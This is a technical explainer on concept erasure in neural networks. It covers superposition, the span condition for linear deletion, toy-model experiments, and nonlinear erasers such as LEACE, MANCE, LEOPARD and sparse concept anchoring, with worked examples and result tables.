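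Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. To rebuild each feature's strength, the network takes the dot product of the compressed numbers with that feature's direction, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, it kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

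Without the ReLU, the loss for equally important features behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length the network can choose. Representing more features lowers the left-hand sum, and overlap between them raises the right-hand one. In such a linear network, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative interference to zero. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap with another feature costs nothing, which explains why opposite pairs are among the first arrangements to appear.

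The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number, the first feature minus the second. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A positive number means that the first is active, and a negative number means that the second is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as absent gives an error of p. For features active 5 percent of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with one feature dropped. At 50 percent, the two errors are equal.

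A linear readout of the same number explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A network can therefore have a feature even if a linear probe for it scores poorly.

### The span condition

Suppose we want a linear map P that sends feature B's direction b to zero and leaves the directions a₁, a₂, … of all other features unchanged. Such a map exists exactly when b lies outside the span of those other directions, meaning that b cannot be written as a sum of their multiples.

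If b lies inside the span, we can write it as b = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …, and then

Pb = c₁Pa₁ + c₂Pa₂ + … = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … = b

So any map that preserves the other features also preserves B.

If b lies outside the span, let t be the part of b perpendicular to it, which is not zero. The map

Px = x − [(t · x) / (t · t)] b

does what we want. It leaves every other feature's direction unchanged because t is perpendicular to it. It sends b to zero because t · b equals t · t. The existence condition for SPLICE is a version of the same requirement, with only one concept to protect.

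When there are more features than dimensions, at most m − 1 features can meet the condition, where m is the number of dimensions. Each feature that meets it adds a dimension that all the others together lack, and the remaining features need at least one dimension between them. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,095 can meet the condition, and only if the other 995,905 all lie on a single line.

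### Three directions in a plane

Take three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The vectors a, b and c add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the other two. A linear map that leaves b and c unchanged therefore leaves a unchanged too.

A network can still use all three features. If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

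Deleting A by orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero. This leaves B at (0, 0.87) and C at (0, −0.87), each with three quarters of its original squared length. When only one of them is active, a readout along its original direction gives 0.75 instead of 1, which is weaker but still usable. When both are active, the activation before the deletion is (−1, 0), and the readout gives 0.5 for each. After the deletion, the activation is (0, 0), and both readouts are 0.

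The same obstacle arises if we try to preserve concept strengths instead of directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) deletes concepts to find out which ones an image classifier needs. It defines ideal erasure as setting one concept's strength to zero while leaving every other strength unchanged. If we measure strengths by dot products, the three strengths in the plane always add up to zero, because the directions do. For the activation (1, 0), they are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ideal erasure of A requires 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to −1, so no activation has these strengths.

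One eraser that Canizales and colleagues tested computes the closest compromise in such cases. Here it gives (0.33, 0), with strengths of 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. Each strength misses its target by 0.33, and A keeps a third of its original strength. Their vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts are small enough that an exact solution can exist in 512 dimensions, a common size for such models. But a solution that is exact for a chosen vocabulary may still change any concept outside it.

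### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Orthogonal deletion of one feature takes r² from the squared length of another, where r is the cosine between them. If all directions have length 1, the total taken from the other features is therefore the sum of the squared cosines. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on this sum. For n features in m dimensions, counting every ordered pair, it is at least

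n(n − m) / m

The bound follows from the n × n matrix of all the cosines, including each feature's cosine of 1 with itself. The diagonal adds up to n, so the eigenvalues do too. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same number as the squared eigenvalues. That number is smallest when all m eigenvalues equal n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting n for the diagonal leaves the bound, n²/m − n.

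Dividing by n gives the average for deleting one feature:

(n − m) / m = 1,000,000 / 4,096 − 1 ≈ 243

Each feature starts with one unit of squared length, so deleting a typical one removes at least about 243 units from the rest. Divided among the other 999,999 features, that averages about 0.02 percent of each one's squared length. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the million is an illustration.

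An oblique projection P doesn't avoid this damage, which we can measure by the squared change in each feature's direction. If the directions are spread evenly over the space, the total over all features is n/m times the sum of the squared entries of P − I. That sum is at least 1 for any P that deletes a direction of length 1, so the total is at least n/m, or 244. The deleted feature accounts for 1 of that total. If the directions are spread unevenly, the total is still at least 244 when averaged over the choice of deleted feature.

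Random directions would lose about 244 units, so even the best arrangement hardly improves on chance. Training can still change how the loss is divided among features. If the directions are spread evenly, every other feature may lose 0.02 percent. A network could also produce the same total loss by putting about 244 features on each of 4,096 perpendicular axes. Deleting one feature would then erase the 243 others on its axis and leave everything else intact.

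### Why it matters which features are active together

Damage spread thinly over many features is tolerable if few of them are active at once. Suppose that 50 features other than the target are active at strength 1, and that each has a cosine of about 1/64 with the deleted direction, the typical size in 4,096 dimensions. If the signs are random, the features' components along that direction mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √50/64, or 0.11. If the signs all agree, the sum is 50/64, or 0.78, so the deletion removes nearly as much from the other features as it would from a fully active target. Deletion is therefore dangerous when features that are often active together have cosines of the same sign with the deleted direction.

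The damage must also be compared with the interference already present. When 50 other features are active with random signs, a dot product that reads one feature is already off by about 0.11. Deleting one of those active features changes the reading by only about 1/64, or 0.016. But with 4,096 features active, the original interference would be as large as the signal.

The number of features active at once matters more than the total number of features. Shi and colleagues review a theorem about a single linear readout that must work, within a fixed error, for every combination of k active features. The width this readout needs grows almost as fast as k², but only logarithmically with the total number of features. Doubling the number active at once therefore takes nearly four times the width, while doubling the total makes little difference. A decoder that solves for the active features separately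 on each input can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

Real language models also seem to absorb small errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in six models toward various directions and measured the effect near the last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew quickly past a certain angle.

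They then compared rotations toward one concept, such as gender or wealth, with rotations toward a mixture of two. They summarized the results with an exponent, which is 2 if the model responds the same way to mixtures as to single directions. The exponent was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions. At 2.3, a rotation toward an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5 percent larger than a rotation toward either one to have the same effect. Theory predicts such a difference if a network computes with features in superposition, because the network must filter out interference without filtering out the features.

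The difference is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also call the existing evidence for superposition in language models indirect and say it comes mainly from sparse autoencoders' success at finding interpretable directions. They didn't test deletions. But if their interpretation is right, later layers would correct damage spread over many features better than damage concentrated on one.

### The cost of sparing a close neighbor

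When b lies only just outside the span of the other features, a clean deletion exists but distorts other inputs. For two features with cosine r, an oblique projection stretches some inputs by 1/√(1 − r²), and *Hidden not Deleted*, published in September 2026, contains a proof that no other linear map can do better. Let a and b have length 1, and write

a = rb + √(1 − r²) s

where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to b. Suppose Pa = a and Pb = 0. Applying P to both sides gives

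a = √(1 − r²) Ps

The left side has length 1, so Ps has length 1/√(1 − r²). P therefore amplifies at least one input, s, by that factor, which is 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7.1 at r = 0.99. The deletion at r = 0.99 would increase the variance of noise along s from 1 to about 50.

Settling for an imperfect deletion helps less than we might hope. If P changes a by at most δ, leaves at most ε of b and amplifies nothing by more than K, then

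δ + |r|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − r²)

At r = 0.99 with amplification limited to 2, the right side is 0.72, so a map that removes B completely must change A's direction by at least 72 percent of its length. When A and B point in exactly opposite directions, the right side is 1 for any K, so removing 60 percent of B changes A by at least 60 percent.

### Two features on one axis

The researchers tested the opposite-direction case in a network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and rebuilds them with a ReLU. Each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They placed A and B at opposite ends of one axis and kept the compression weights fixed while training the rest of the network.

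The activation contains only the difference between A and B. An input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no readout can give the correct values for both inputs. Even before any intervention, the network's output for B detected B with an AUROC of only 0.853.

The table gives averages over 30 such networks. Errors are mean squared errors.

| Intervention | Detection of B from its output (AUROC) | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
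|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Training B's output toward zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both deletions hide B and more than double the error on A. An output that was always zero would have an error of about 0.041 on A, so the network has lost essentially all its information about A. The average error on the other 14 features also rises, by about 14 percent with orthogonal projection and 12 percent with LEACE.

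Correlated labels may explain why deleting profession harmed gender in the biographies, but they can't be the reason here, because A and B are independent. LEACE does barely better than orthogonal projection because its advantage comes from choosing what to preserve when directions differ, and the directions for A and B lie on the same line.

### Silencing an output without removing the feature

For the last row of the table, the researchers left the activations alone and instead trained the network to output a small value for B, while still rewarding it for rebuilding all the features. The error on A didn't change, because each output has its own weights, and adjusting the weights for B doesn't affect the other outputs.

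A linear probe still detects B in the activation with an AUROC of 0.867, the same as before, because the weights that produce the activation were held fixed. By the measures used for concept erasure, there is no interference with A, and B leaks completely.

The training objective didn't even require the output to become useless. For a true strength t and an output y, it penalized

(y − t)² / 16 + y²

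which is smallest at y = t/17. Dividing B's output by 17 would therefore have served the purpose, and a detector could have used the smaller numbers just as well. Instead, training mostly pushed the value below zero before the ReLU, which then clipped it.

When the researchers restored a single number, the constant added to B's output, to its value from before the suppression, the AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.820. In a larger set of 100 networks, the restored output detected 35.5 percent of the inputs containing B, with false alarms on 1.1 percent of the others. This recovery requires a saved copy of the old constant, so an attacker with only the released model couldn't carry it out.

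A larger output does not by itself mean that B has been recovered. The researchers also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes negative values positive instead of setting them to zero. Suppose the constant is −0.5, B adds 0.3 and A subtracts 0.3. The value is then −0.2 for B and −0.8 for A, so the output is 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A, and A is more likely to be mistaken for B. In the 100 networks, the AUROC fell to 0.159, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

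Whether the one-number repair works also depends on the network's design. With another trainable layer before the output, restoring the constant raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851, so no repair was needed.

### Letting the directions move

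The span condition applies to a linear edit of fixed directions. Retraining the weights that produce the activations can move the directions. When the researchers retrained these weights while suppressing B, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The average error on the other 15 features fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Networks retrained without suppressing B reached 0.0165, so most of that drop came from the extra training.

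The length of B's direction shrank to 0.0025 even when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. When they repeated this with B set to zero in every input, its direction kept its full length. B is independent of the other features, so it only adds noise to their outputs. Training removes it, which makes room for the other features. *Hidden not Deleted* includes a proof that, with the rest of the network held fixed, the error from this noise grows with the square of the length of B's direction.

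Even then, a non-linear probe built from decision trees detected B with an AUROC of about 0.72, down from 0.93. Adding noise equal to 10 percent of the activation's original size reduced this to about 0.5. The remaining trace of B was therefore faint, and a linear probe would have missed it.

### How often opposite pairs arise

The researchers had placed A and B on one axis by hand. To test whether training does this by itself, they trained 1,200 networks with different numbers of dimensions and levels of sparsity. They also varied how often A and B occurred together, by sometimes deleting one from inputs that contained both. They counted a pair as opposite if its cosine was below −0.9.

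| Share of joint occurrences broken up | Networks with A and B opposite |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 of 240 |
| 25% | 61 of 240 |
| 50% | 76 of 240 |
| 75% | 89 of 240 |
| 100% | 116 of 240 |

Features that never occur together are thus the most likely to share an axis. We would expect this from the two-feature example, where errors arise only when both features occur. However, breaking up the pairs also makes A and B rarer, which may explain some of the increase. If each starts out in half of all inputs, breaking up every pair lowers this to 37.5 percent.

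Deleting two features that point in opposite directions is harmless if they are values of one concept. Someone who deletes gender, for example, wants to remove both "male" and "female". It is a problem if the features are unrelated and rarely occur in the same input, because a test on inputs containing the feature meant to be deleted would usually miss the damage to the other.

### Features that occur together

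Features that often occur together can overlap for the opposite reason. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The features in this data are fully known and have realistic correlations.

In these networks, interference often helps. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, and their directions overlap, so "December" strengthens the output for "Christmas". When "December" appears without "Christmas", a negative constant and the ReLU prevent a false positive for "Christmas".

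The clearest case is "Beatles", which the network could hardly rebuild when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the output. Other words improved the result in 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles".

Deleting the direction of such a helpful word should therefore harm the features it supports, in the passages where those features occur. This is an inference from the geometry, because Prieto and colleagues did not run deletions. With an opposite pair, a test on passages containing the deleted feature would not detect the damage to the other feature, but here the same test would.

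Correlated labels can cause an eraser to estimate the wrong subspace. If the network's training data had the same correlation, the network may also have learned overlapping directions because of it. Using a balanced sample corrects the estimate but does not remove the overlap from the network.

Overlap of this kind can take a recognizable shape. The months of the year, for example, formed a circle because neighboring months occur together more often than distant ones. No month was perpendicular to all the others, yet a linear decoder explained 98 percent of their variance. Such shapes can also arise without correlated data. In a network trained to compare the positions of cities, the cities formed a map because the network had learned their coordinates, even though no cities were correlated in its training data.

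The kind of overlap a network uses depends on how many dimensions it has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features with correlations like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the features formed a circle. With 6 to 10, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each had its own perpendicular direction. A penalty on large weights, common in language model training, also favors helpful overlap. Giving n features full-length directions in m dimensions requires squared weights that add up to about n, while relying on the correlations requires only about m.

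One network can contain both features that a linear decoder can recover and features that require a non-linear one. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a chosen standard, and only a non-linear decoder could recover another 4,073 to the same standard. For those 4,073 words, low leakage under a linear probe would mean little.

Adding dimensions separates some concepts sooner than others. As Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the directions for the months became perpendicular to one another while those for the Roman numerals I to X still overlapped in an ordered pattern. At that size, an orthogonal projection could delete "March" without affecting the other months, but deleting "IV" would change the other numerals.

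## Concepts stored by magnitude rather than direction

A network can give each feature its own direction even when it has more features than dimensions, but it can also store two pieces of information along the same directions and tell them apart by magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such a code in small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

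### Two symbols on the same directions

Suppose the symbols a, b and c have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a network stores a sequence of two symbols as

v(first) + 0.1 v(second)

The sequence "ba" becomes (0.1, 1, 0). To read it, a decoder finds the largest entry, which stands for b, and subtracts b's direction. That leaves (0.1, 0, 0), which it multiplies by 10 to get a's direction.

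Each direction is used for both positions, so deleting a's direction removes a whether it comes first or second. "ba" becomes (0, 1, 0) and loses its second symbol. "ab", stored as (1, 0.1, 0), becomes (0, 0.1, 0) and loses its first, so the decoder now starts with b.

Hiding one position completely from linear probes does even more damage. If all nine sequences are equally common, the average activation for sequences that start with a is v(a) plus a constant vector. For sequences that end with a, it is 0.1 v(a) plus another constant vector. The differences between the three symbols' averages therefore span the same plane for both positions, and a linear eraser has to delete that plane. Afterwards every sequence has the activation (0.37, 0.37, 0.37). The two symbols are independent, so correlated labels don't explain the damage. SPLICE can't prevent it because it would have to protect the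 same plane it deletes.

A non-linear eraser can remove either symbol and keep the other. Subtracting 1 from the largest entry removes the first symbol and leaves 0.1 v(second). Rounding every entry to the nearest whole number removes the second symbol and leaves v(first).

In a longer sequence, each new symbol needs a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues built a toy decoder in which each symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. This ratio, γ, has to be below one half because the later symbols can add up to almost γ/(1 − γ) times the current one. If γ were 0.6, the sequence "abbb" would contain 1 unit of a and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 = 1.18 units of b, so the decoder would wrongly output b first.

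### What the networks learned

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) on a million random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single list of numbers, the state. After reading a sequence, each network had to repeat it from its state, with each token it produced fed back as the next input. Networks with 48 numbers in the state repeated 95 percent of new sequences exactly, those with 64 repeated 97 percent, and those with 128 to 1,024 repeated essentially all.

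To find out how the state stores a sequence, the experimenters edited it and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence exactly. They compared three edits:

- **One subspace per position.** They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, and copied a position's dimensions from another sequence.
- **One subspace per pair.** This edit is the same, except that each subspace holds two neighboring tokens.
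- **Rescaled token.** They learned one vector per symbol and added the new symbol's vector minus the old one's, multiplied by a scale that depends on the position.

They also trained probes to recover the whole sequence from the state. The peeling probe predicts one token, subtracts it at the appropriate scale, and repeats this for the next token. The table gives success rates in percent for each state size.

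| Test | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit: one subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit: rescaled token | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Small neural network as probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Peeling probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

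In the two smallest networks, only the methods based on scale work. In the two largest, each position has its own subspace, so a projection could remove one token without removing the others.

The difference shows in the GRU's gates, which control how much of each new token enters each dimension of the state. In the largest network, gates shut abruptly at different times, so each group of dimensions retains a different token. In the 64-number network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token is stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before it.

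Success with the rescaled-token edit alone does not establish a magnitude code, because the edit has a separate scale for every dimension and so can imitate separate subspaces. This is probably why it also works in the large networks. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that this edit works there while linear edits and probes fail. The scale also has to change with position in the right way. Fixing two of the numbers that control this change reduced success in the 64-number network from 87 to 21 percent.

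Lack of space doesn't fully explain the magnitude code. 64-number networks that did not receive their own output during repetition still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered 89 percent of their sequences. Without that feedback, a network can't easily subtract the token it has just produced, so a layered code would be of little use.

The claim that some non-linear map separates a network's concepts is almost empty unless the map is simple or specified in advance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network, and it reports near-perfect matches even in networks with random weights.

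### Shrinking and turning

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) later studied real words, using a recurrent network trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words one speech sound at a time. Each sound's contribution was smaller at later positions, as in the small GRUs, but its direction also changed, so that the same sound at two distant positions had nearly perpendicular directions.

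Momeni and colleagues edited the network's state to change one sound, turning a real word into a made-up one. Scaling alone succeeded 63 percent of the time, and scaling with rotation succeeded 72 percent of the time. Copying a subspace for each position never worked, and copying one for each pair worked 17 percent of the time. The rotation means that early and late positions overlap less than in a pure magnitude code, but it does not mean that each position has its own subspace. They tested only one network and suggest checking whether larger networks rotate the directions further, toward right angles.

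It isn't clear whether large language models use magnitude codes. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained language model both uses and stores non-linearly. Many language models rescale activations to a standard size between layers. This removes overall length as a signal but preserves the ratio between two parts of an activation, so v(first) + 0.1 v(second) would still be readable. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that magnitude in some of these models carries information about how deeply a word is nested in a sentence.

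Concepts stored along a curve are easier to remove than concepts stored by magnitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that Llama 2-7b places the release years of songs, films and books along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A linear subspace contains the whole curve, so projecting out that subspace can remove it.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

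LEACE can also fail to remove a concept stored by magnitude. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for label A, and 3 or −3 equally often for label B. The coordinate averages zero for both labels, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a probe that squares it gets 1 for A and 9 for B.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of this kind of information remains in practice. They erased gender, sycophancy and safety from the activations of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover each concept. After LEACE, the network still beat a constant guess by about 18 percentage points on average. The margin varied greatly by concept. Sycophancy was nearly unreadable after linear methods, while gender and safety were not.

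An early remedy was to apply linear erasure to a longer list of features. If we add the square of the coordinate to the example, the squares average 1 for one label and 9 for the other, and a linear eraser can remove that difference. A kernel makes such lists practical because it computes dot products between them without writing them out. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) trained a projection of the longer list against a classifier that tried to predict gender, then trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary activations.

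On word vectors, erasing with a kernel worked mainly against classifiers that used the same kernel. When both used the same polynomial kernel, accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99 percent to 59 percent on average. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98 percent, and a small neural network reached 97 percent regardless of which kernel was used for erasing. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* explains that erasing linearly in a longer list of features stops only probes that are linear in those features.

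Profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 76.9 to 74.2 percent. That small drop is weak evidence that the removal was selective, because gender could still be decoded almost perfectly from the word vectors.

### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare the full distributions of activations for each label instead of their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that makes these distributions as similar as possible. It scores any two activations by a similarity that is 1 if they coincide and falls toward 0 with distance. The difference between labels A and B is then

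average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The squared maximum mean discrepancy, with similarity measured as exp(−distance²/2), is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the coordinate that is ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other, the average similarity is 0.57 within the first group, 0.50 within the second, and 0.07 between the two. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.93, although the groups have equal averages.

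The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. On the biographies, a version that starts with a LEACE-style projection gave these results for non-linear probes:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Reducing the number of dimensions from 150 to 50 brings gender accuracy 1.8 points closer to the 53.5 percent achieved by always guessing the same gender, but lowers profession accuracy by 11.4 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no number of dimensions is best for every purpose.

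LEOPARD has a non-linear training goal, but its eraser is a projection, so it can't subtract the largest entry from a magnitude code. It can only delete directions that both symbols use. This restriction also showed in results on tweets labeled by race, which the data set infers from dialect. With 15 dimensions kept, a probe still predicted race with 57.2 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. Two older non-linear erasers did better on both measures, with 53.7 percent accuracy for race and 73.9 percent for sentiment.

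### Small steps among natural activations

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, edits each activation separately. It rests on the idea that natural activations occupy a small, curved part of the space, and that edits which stay there do less harm to other concepts. Its strongest version works as follows:

1. LEACE equalizes the labels' averages, and a further projection deletes the two directions along which their spreads differ most.
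2. A small neural network learns to predict the concept from what is left. Its gradient at an activation gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
3. The method finds the activation's nearest neighbors among unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on the directions of greater variation.
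4. It reduces the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbors.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds, retraining the network every eight.

Each of the three concepts was paired with another concept to protect, such as gender with profession. With 13 models, that made 39 text settings. Avitan and colleagues set limits on how much accuracy the protected concept could lose and, for each limit, reported the round with the least leakage. The table gives average leakage in points above a constant guess, with the number of settings that stayed within the limit in parentheses.

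| Eraser | Loss up to 1 point | Up to 3 points | Up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE without the neighbor restriction | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE, strongest version | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) |

The middle row supports the idea behind the method, since it uses the same first step and the same kind of probe but allows edits in any direction. But it also uses a single step size instead of individual ones, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of direction.

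Gender was the hardest concept to erase. MANCE reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a loss of at most one point in profession accuracy, and in 12 with a loss of up to five points. Erasure caused similar losses on photographs of faces. When the protected attributes were those most correlated with the erased one, MANCE kept the loss within one point for 19 of 40 attributes and within three points for 34.

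These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters appear to have picked the best round using the same examples they used for the final scores. They also measured harm only to the concepts they had labeled. And "chance" means only that one small neural network did no better than guessing. In the 64-number GRU, a small neural network recovered 4 percent of the sequences while the peeling probe recovered 97 percent, so the information may still be there when one non-linear probe fails to find it.

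### How much harm is unavoidable

On the biographies, density matching mostly trades off hiding gender against keeping profession. MANCE improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Neither method has been shown to separate a magnitude code, which would require an edit such as subtracting the largest entry.

The true profession predicts gender with 62 percent accuracy, which limits profession accuracy after erasure less than these losses might suggest. If a probe on the erased activations named the profession correctly 92 percent of the time, guessing gender from its answers would be right at least 62 − 8 = 54 percent of the time, which is no better than a constant guess. The probe's answers are certain to reveal gender only if its accuracy is above 92 percent, and probes on BERT reach about 80 percent before any erasure. The correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that profession accuracy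 has to fall from 80 percent, although a probe would have to make its errors on the right people to keep gender hidden.

The loss also depends on the model. The *Obliviator* paper applied one non-linear eraser to the biographies in several models, and profession survived better in Llama and DeepSeek than in BERT or GPT-2. When the eraser also had the profession labels, profession accuracy in DeepSeek had dropped only a little by the time gender accuracy reached chance. Every model received the same biographies, so much of the harm in BERT must come from how BERT represents them.

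## Training a network to keep one concept on its own axis

If the harm from an erasure depends partly on how a network represents its concepts, training could prevent some of it by reserving a direction for a concept. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) did this for the color red in a small network. They could then delete red's axis from the weights without damaging other colors, but only if training had also kept the other colors off that axis.

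### Reserving an axis for red

The network is an autoencoder. It takes a color as three numbers (the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 1), turns it into an activation of four or five numbers, and rebuilds the color from that activation. It scales every activation to length 1, so only the direction carries information.

Before training, Fraser and Wielopolski chose the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0), for red. They added several penalties to the usual one for rebuilding colors badly. For an activation z, these are:

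| Term | Penalty | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (cosine)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of activations | all colors |
| Attraction to red's direction | 1 − z · v | colors labeled red |
| Repulsion from the opposite direction | max(0, −z · v) | all colors |
| Repulsion from the whole axis | (z · v)² | all colors |

The separation term stops activations from bunching together. Because of the high power, it affects only pairs that are nearly identical or nearly opposite. The penalty is 0.37 at a cosine of 0.99 but only 0.00003 at 0.9. The first network used separation and attraction, and a later one added the two repelling terms.

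Very few examples had labels, and the labels were noisy. Pure red received the label "red" only 8 percent of the time, and an orange halfway between red and yellow would receive it 0.8 percent of the time. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label. The labeling formula implies that only about 15 of those were pure red and most of the rest were nearby shades. Only the other terms constrained the positions of unlabeled colors, and similar colors tended to end up close together.

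The strength of each term changed during the 1,500 training steps. In the first network, attraction was strongest in the middle of training, then weakened so that the later steps mainly trained the network to rebuild colors. In the later network, repulsion from the axis started strong, which cleared the axis while the network's layout was still easy to change. Attraction took over from about step 200, and repulsion from the axis had almost disappeared by step 750. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed set of strengths that worked well.

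### Suppressing red while the network runs

Suppression, the milder intervention, subtracts the red component from each activation without changing the weights. Pure red then has an activation near zero, so the rebuilt color depends mainly on the decoder's constants. If those produce a middle gray, the mean squared error for red should be 0.25. In the first network, the error for red rose from 0.000 to 0.284, while the errors for lime, purple, black, gray and white stayed at 0.00.

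Removing red damaged related colors in proportion to the square of their similarity to red. An orthogonal projection should produce this pattern, since the squared length it removes is the squared cosine with red. Fraser and Wielopolski measured similarity from hue, saturation and brightness instead of from the activations. By their formula, a vivid orange 30 degrees from red on the color wheel has a similarity of 0.67, so it should be damaged 44 percent as much as red. Squared similarity explained 99 percent of the variation in error in the network they selected, and 95 percent on average over 60 training runs.

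If suppression were a plain projection, it should have damaged cyan, the opposite of red, as well as red. The main text gives the formula z − (z · v)v, which sends both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) to zero. Cyan lies on the negative side of the axis in this network, yet suppression left its error at 0.00.

The suppression method described in an appendix multiplies the subtracted part by a strength that depends on max(0, z · v), which is zero for every activation on the negative side. Suppression therefore acts only on red's side of the axis, and this rule is why cyan survives even though it shares red's axis.

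The exact rule is a little unclear. In the appendix, the strength equals the cosine with red, so an activation with a cosine of 0.5 would lose only 0.25 units of its red component, and damage would grow with the fourth power of the cosine. But a full projection applied only on red's side would fit both the squared relationship and the result for cyan.

A one-sided edit is not a linear map, so it can remove one of two concepts that share an axis. It works here because no color is both red and cyan, but it would not work for the opposite pairs described earlier, whose two features can be active at once.

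After suppression, a probe could also detect red easily by measuring activation length, because pure red's activation shrinks almost to zero while activations far from red keep a length of 1. The experiments measured only how well the network rebuilt each color, not whether a new probe or decoder could recover red.

### Deleting the axis from the weights

Someone who receives a network's weights can switch suppression off. To delete the concept permanently, Fraser and Wielopolski zero out all the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The network still scales the vector of remaining coordinates to length 1.

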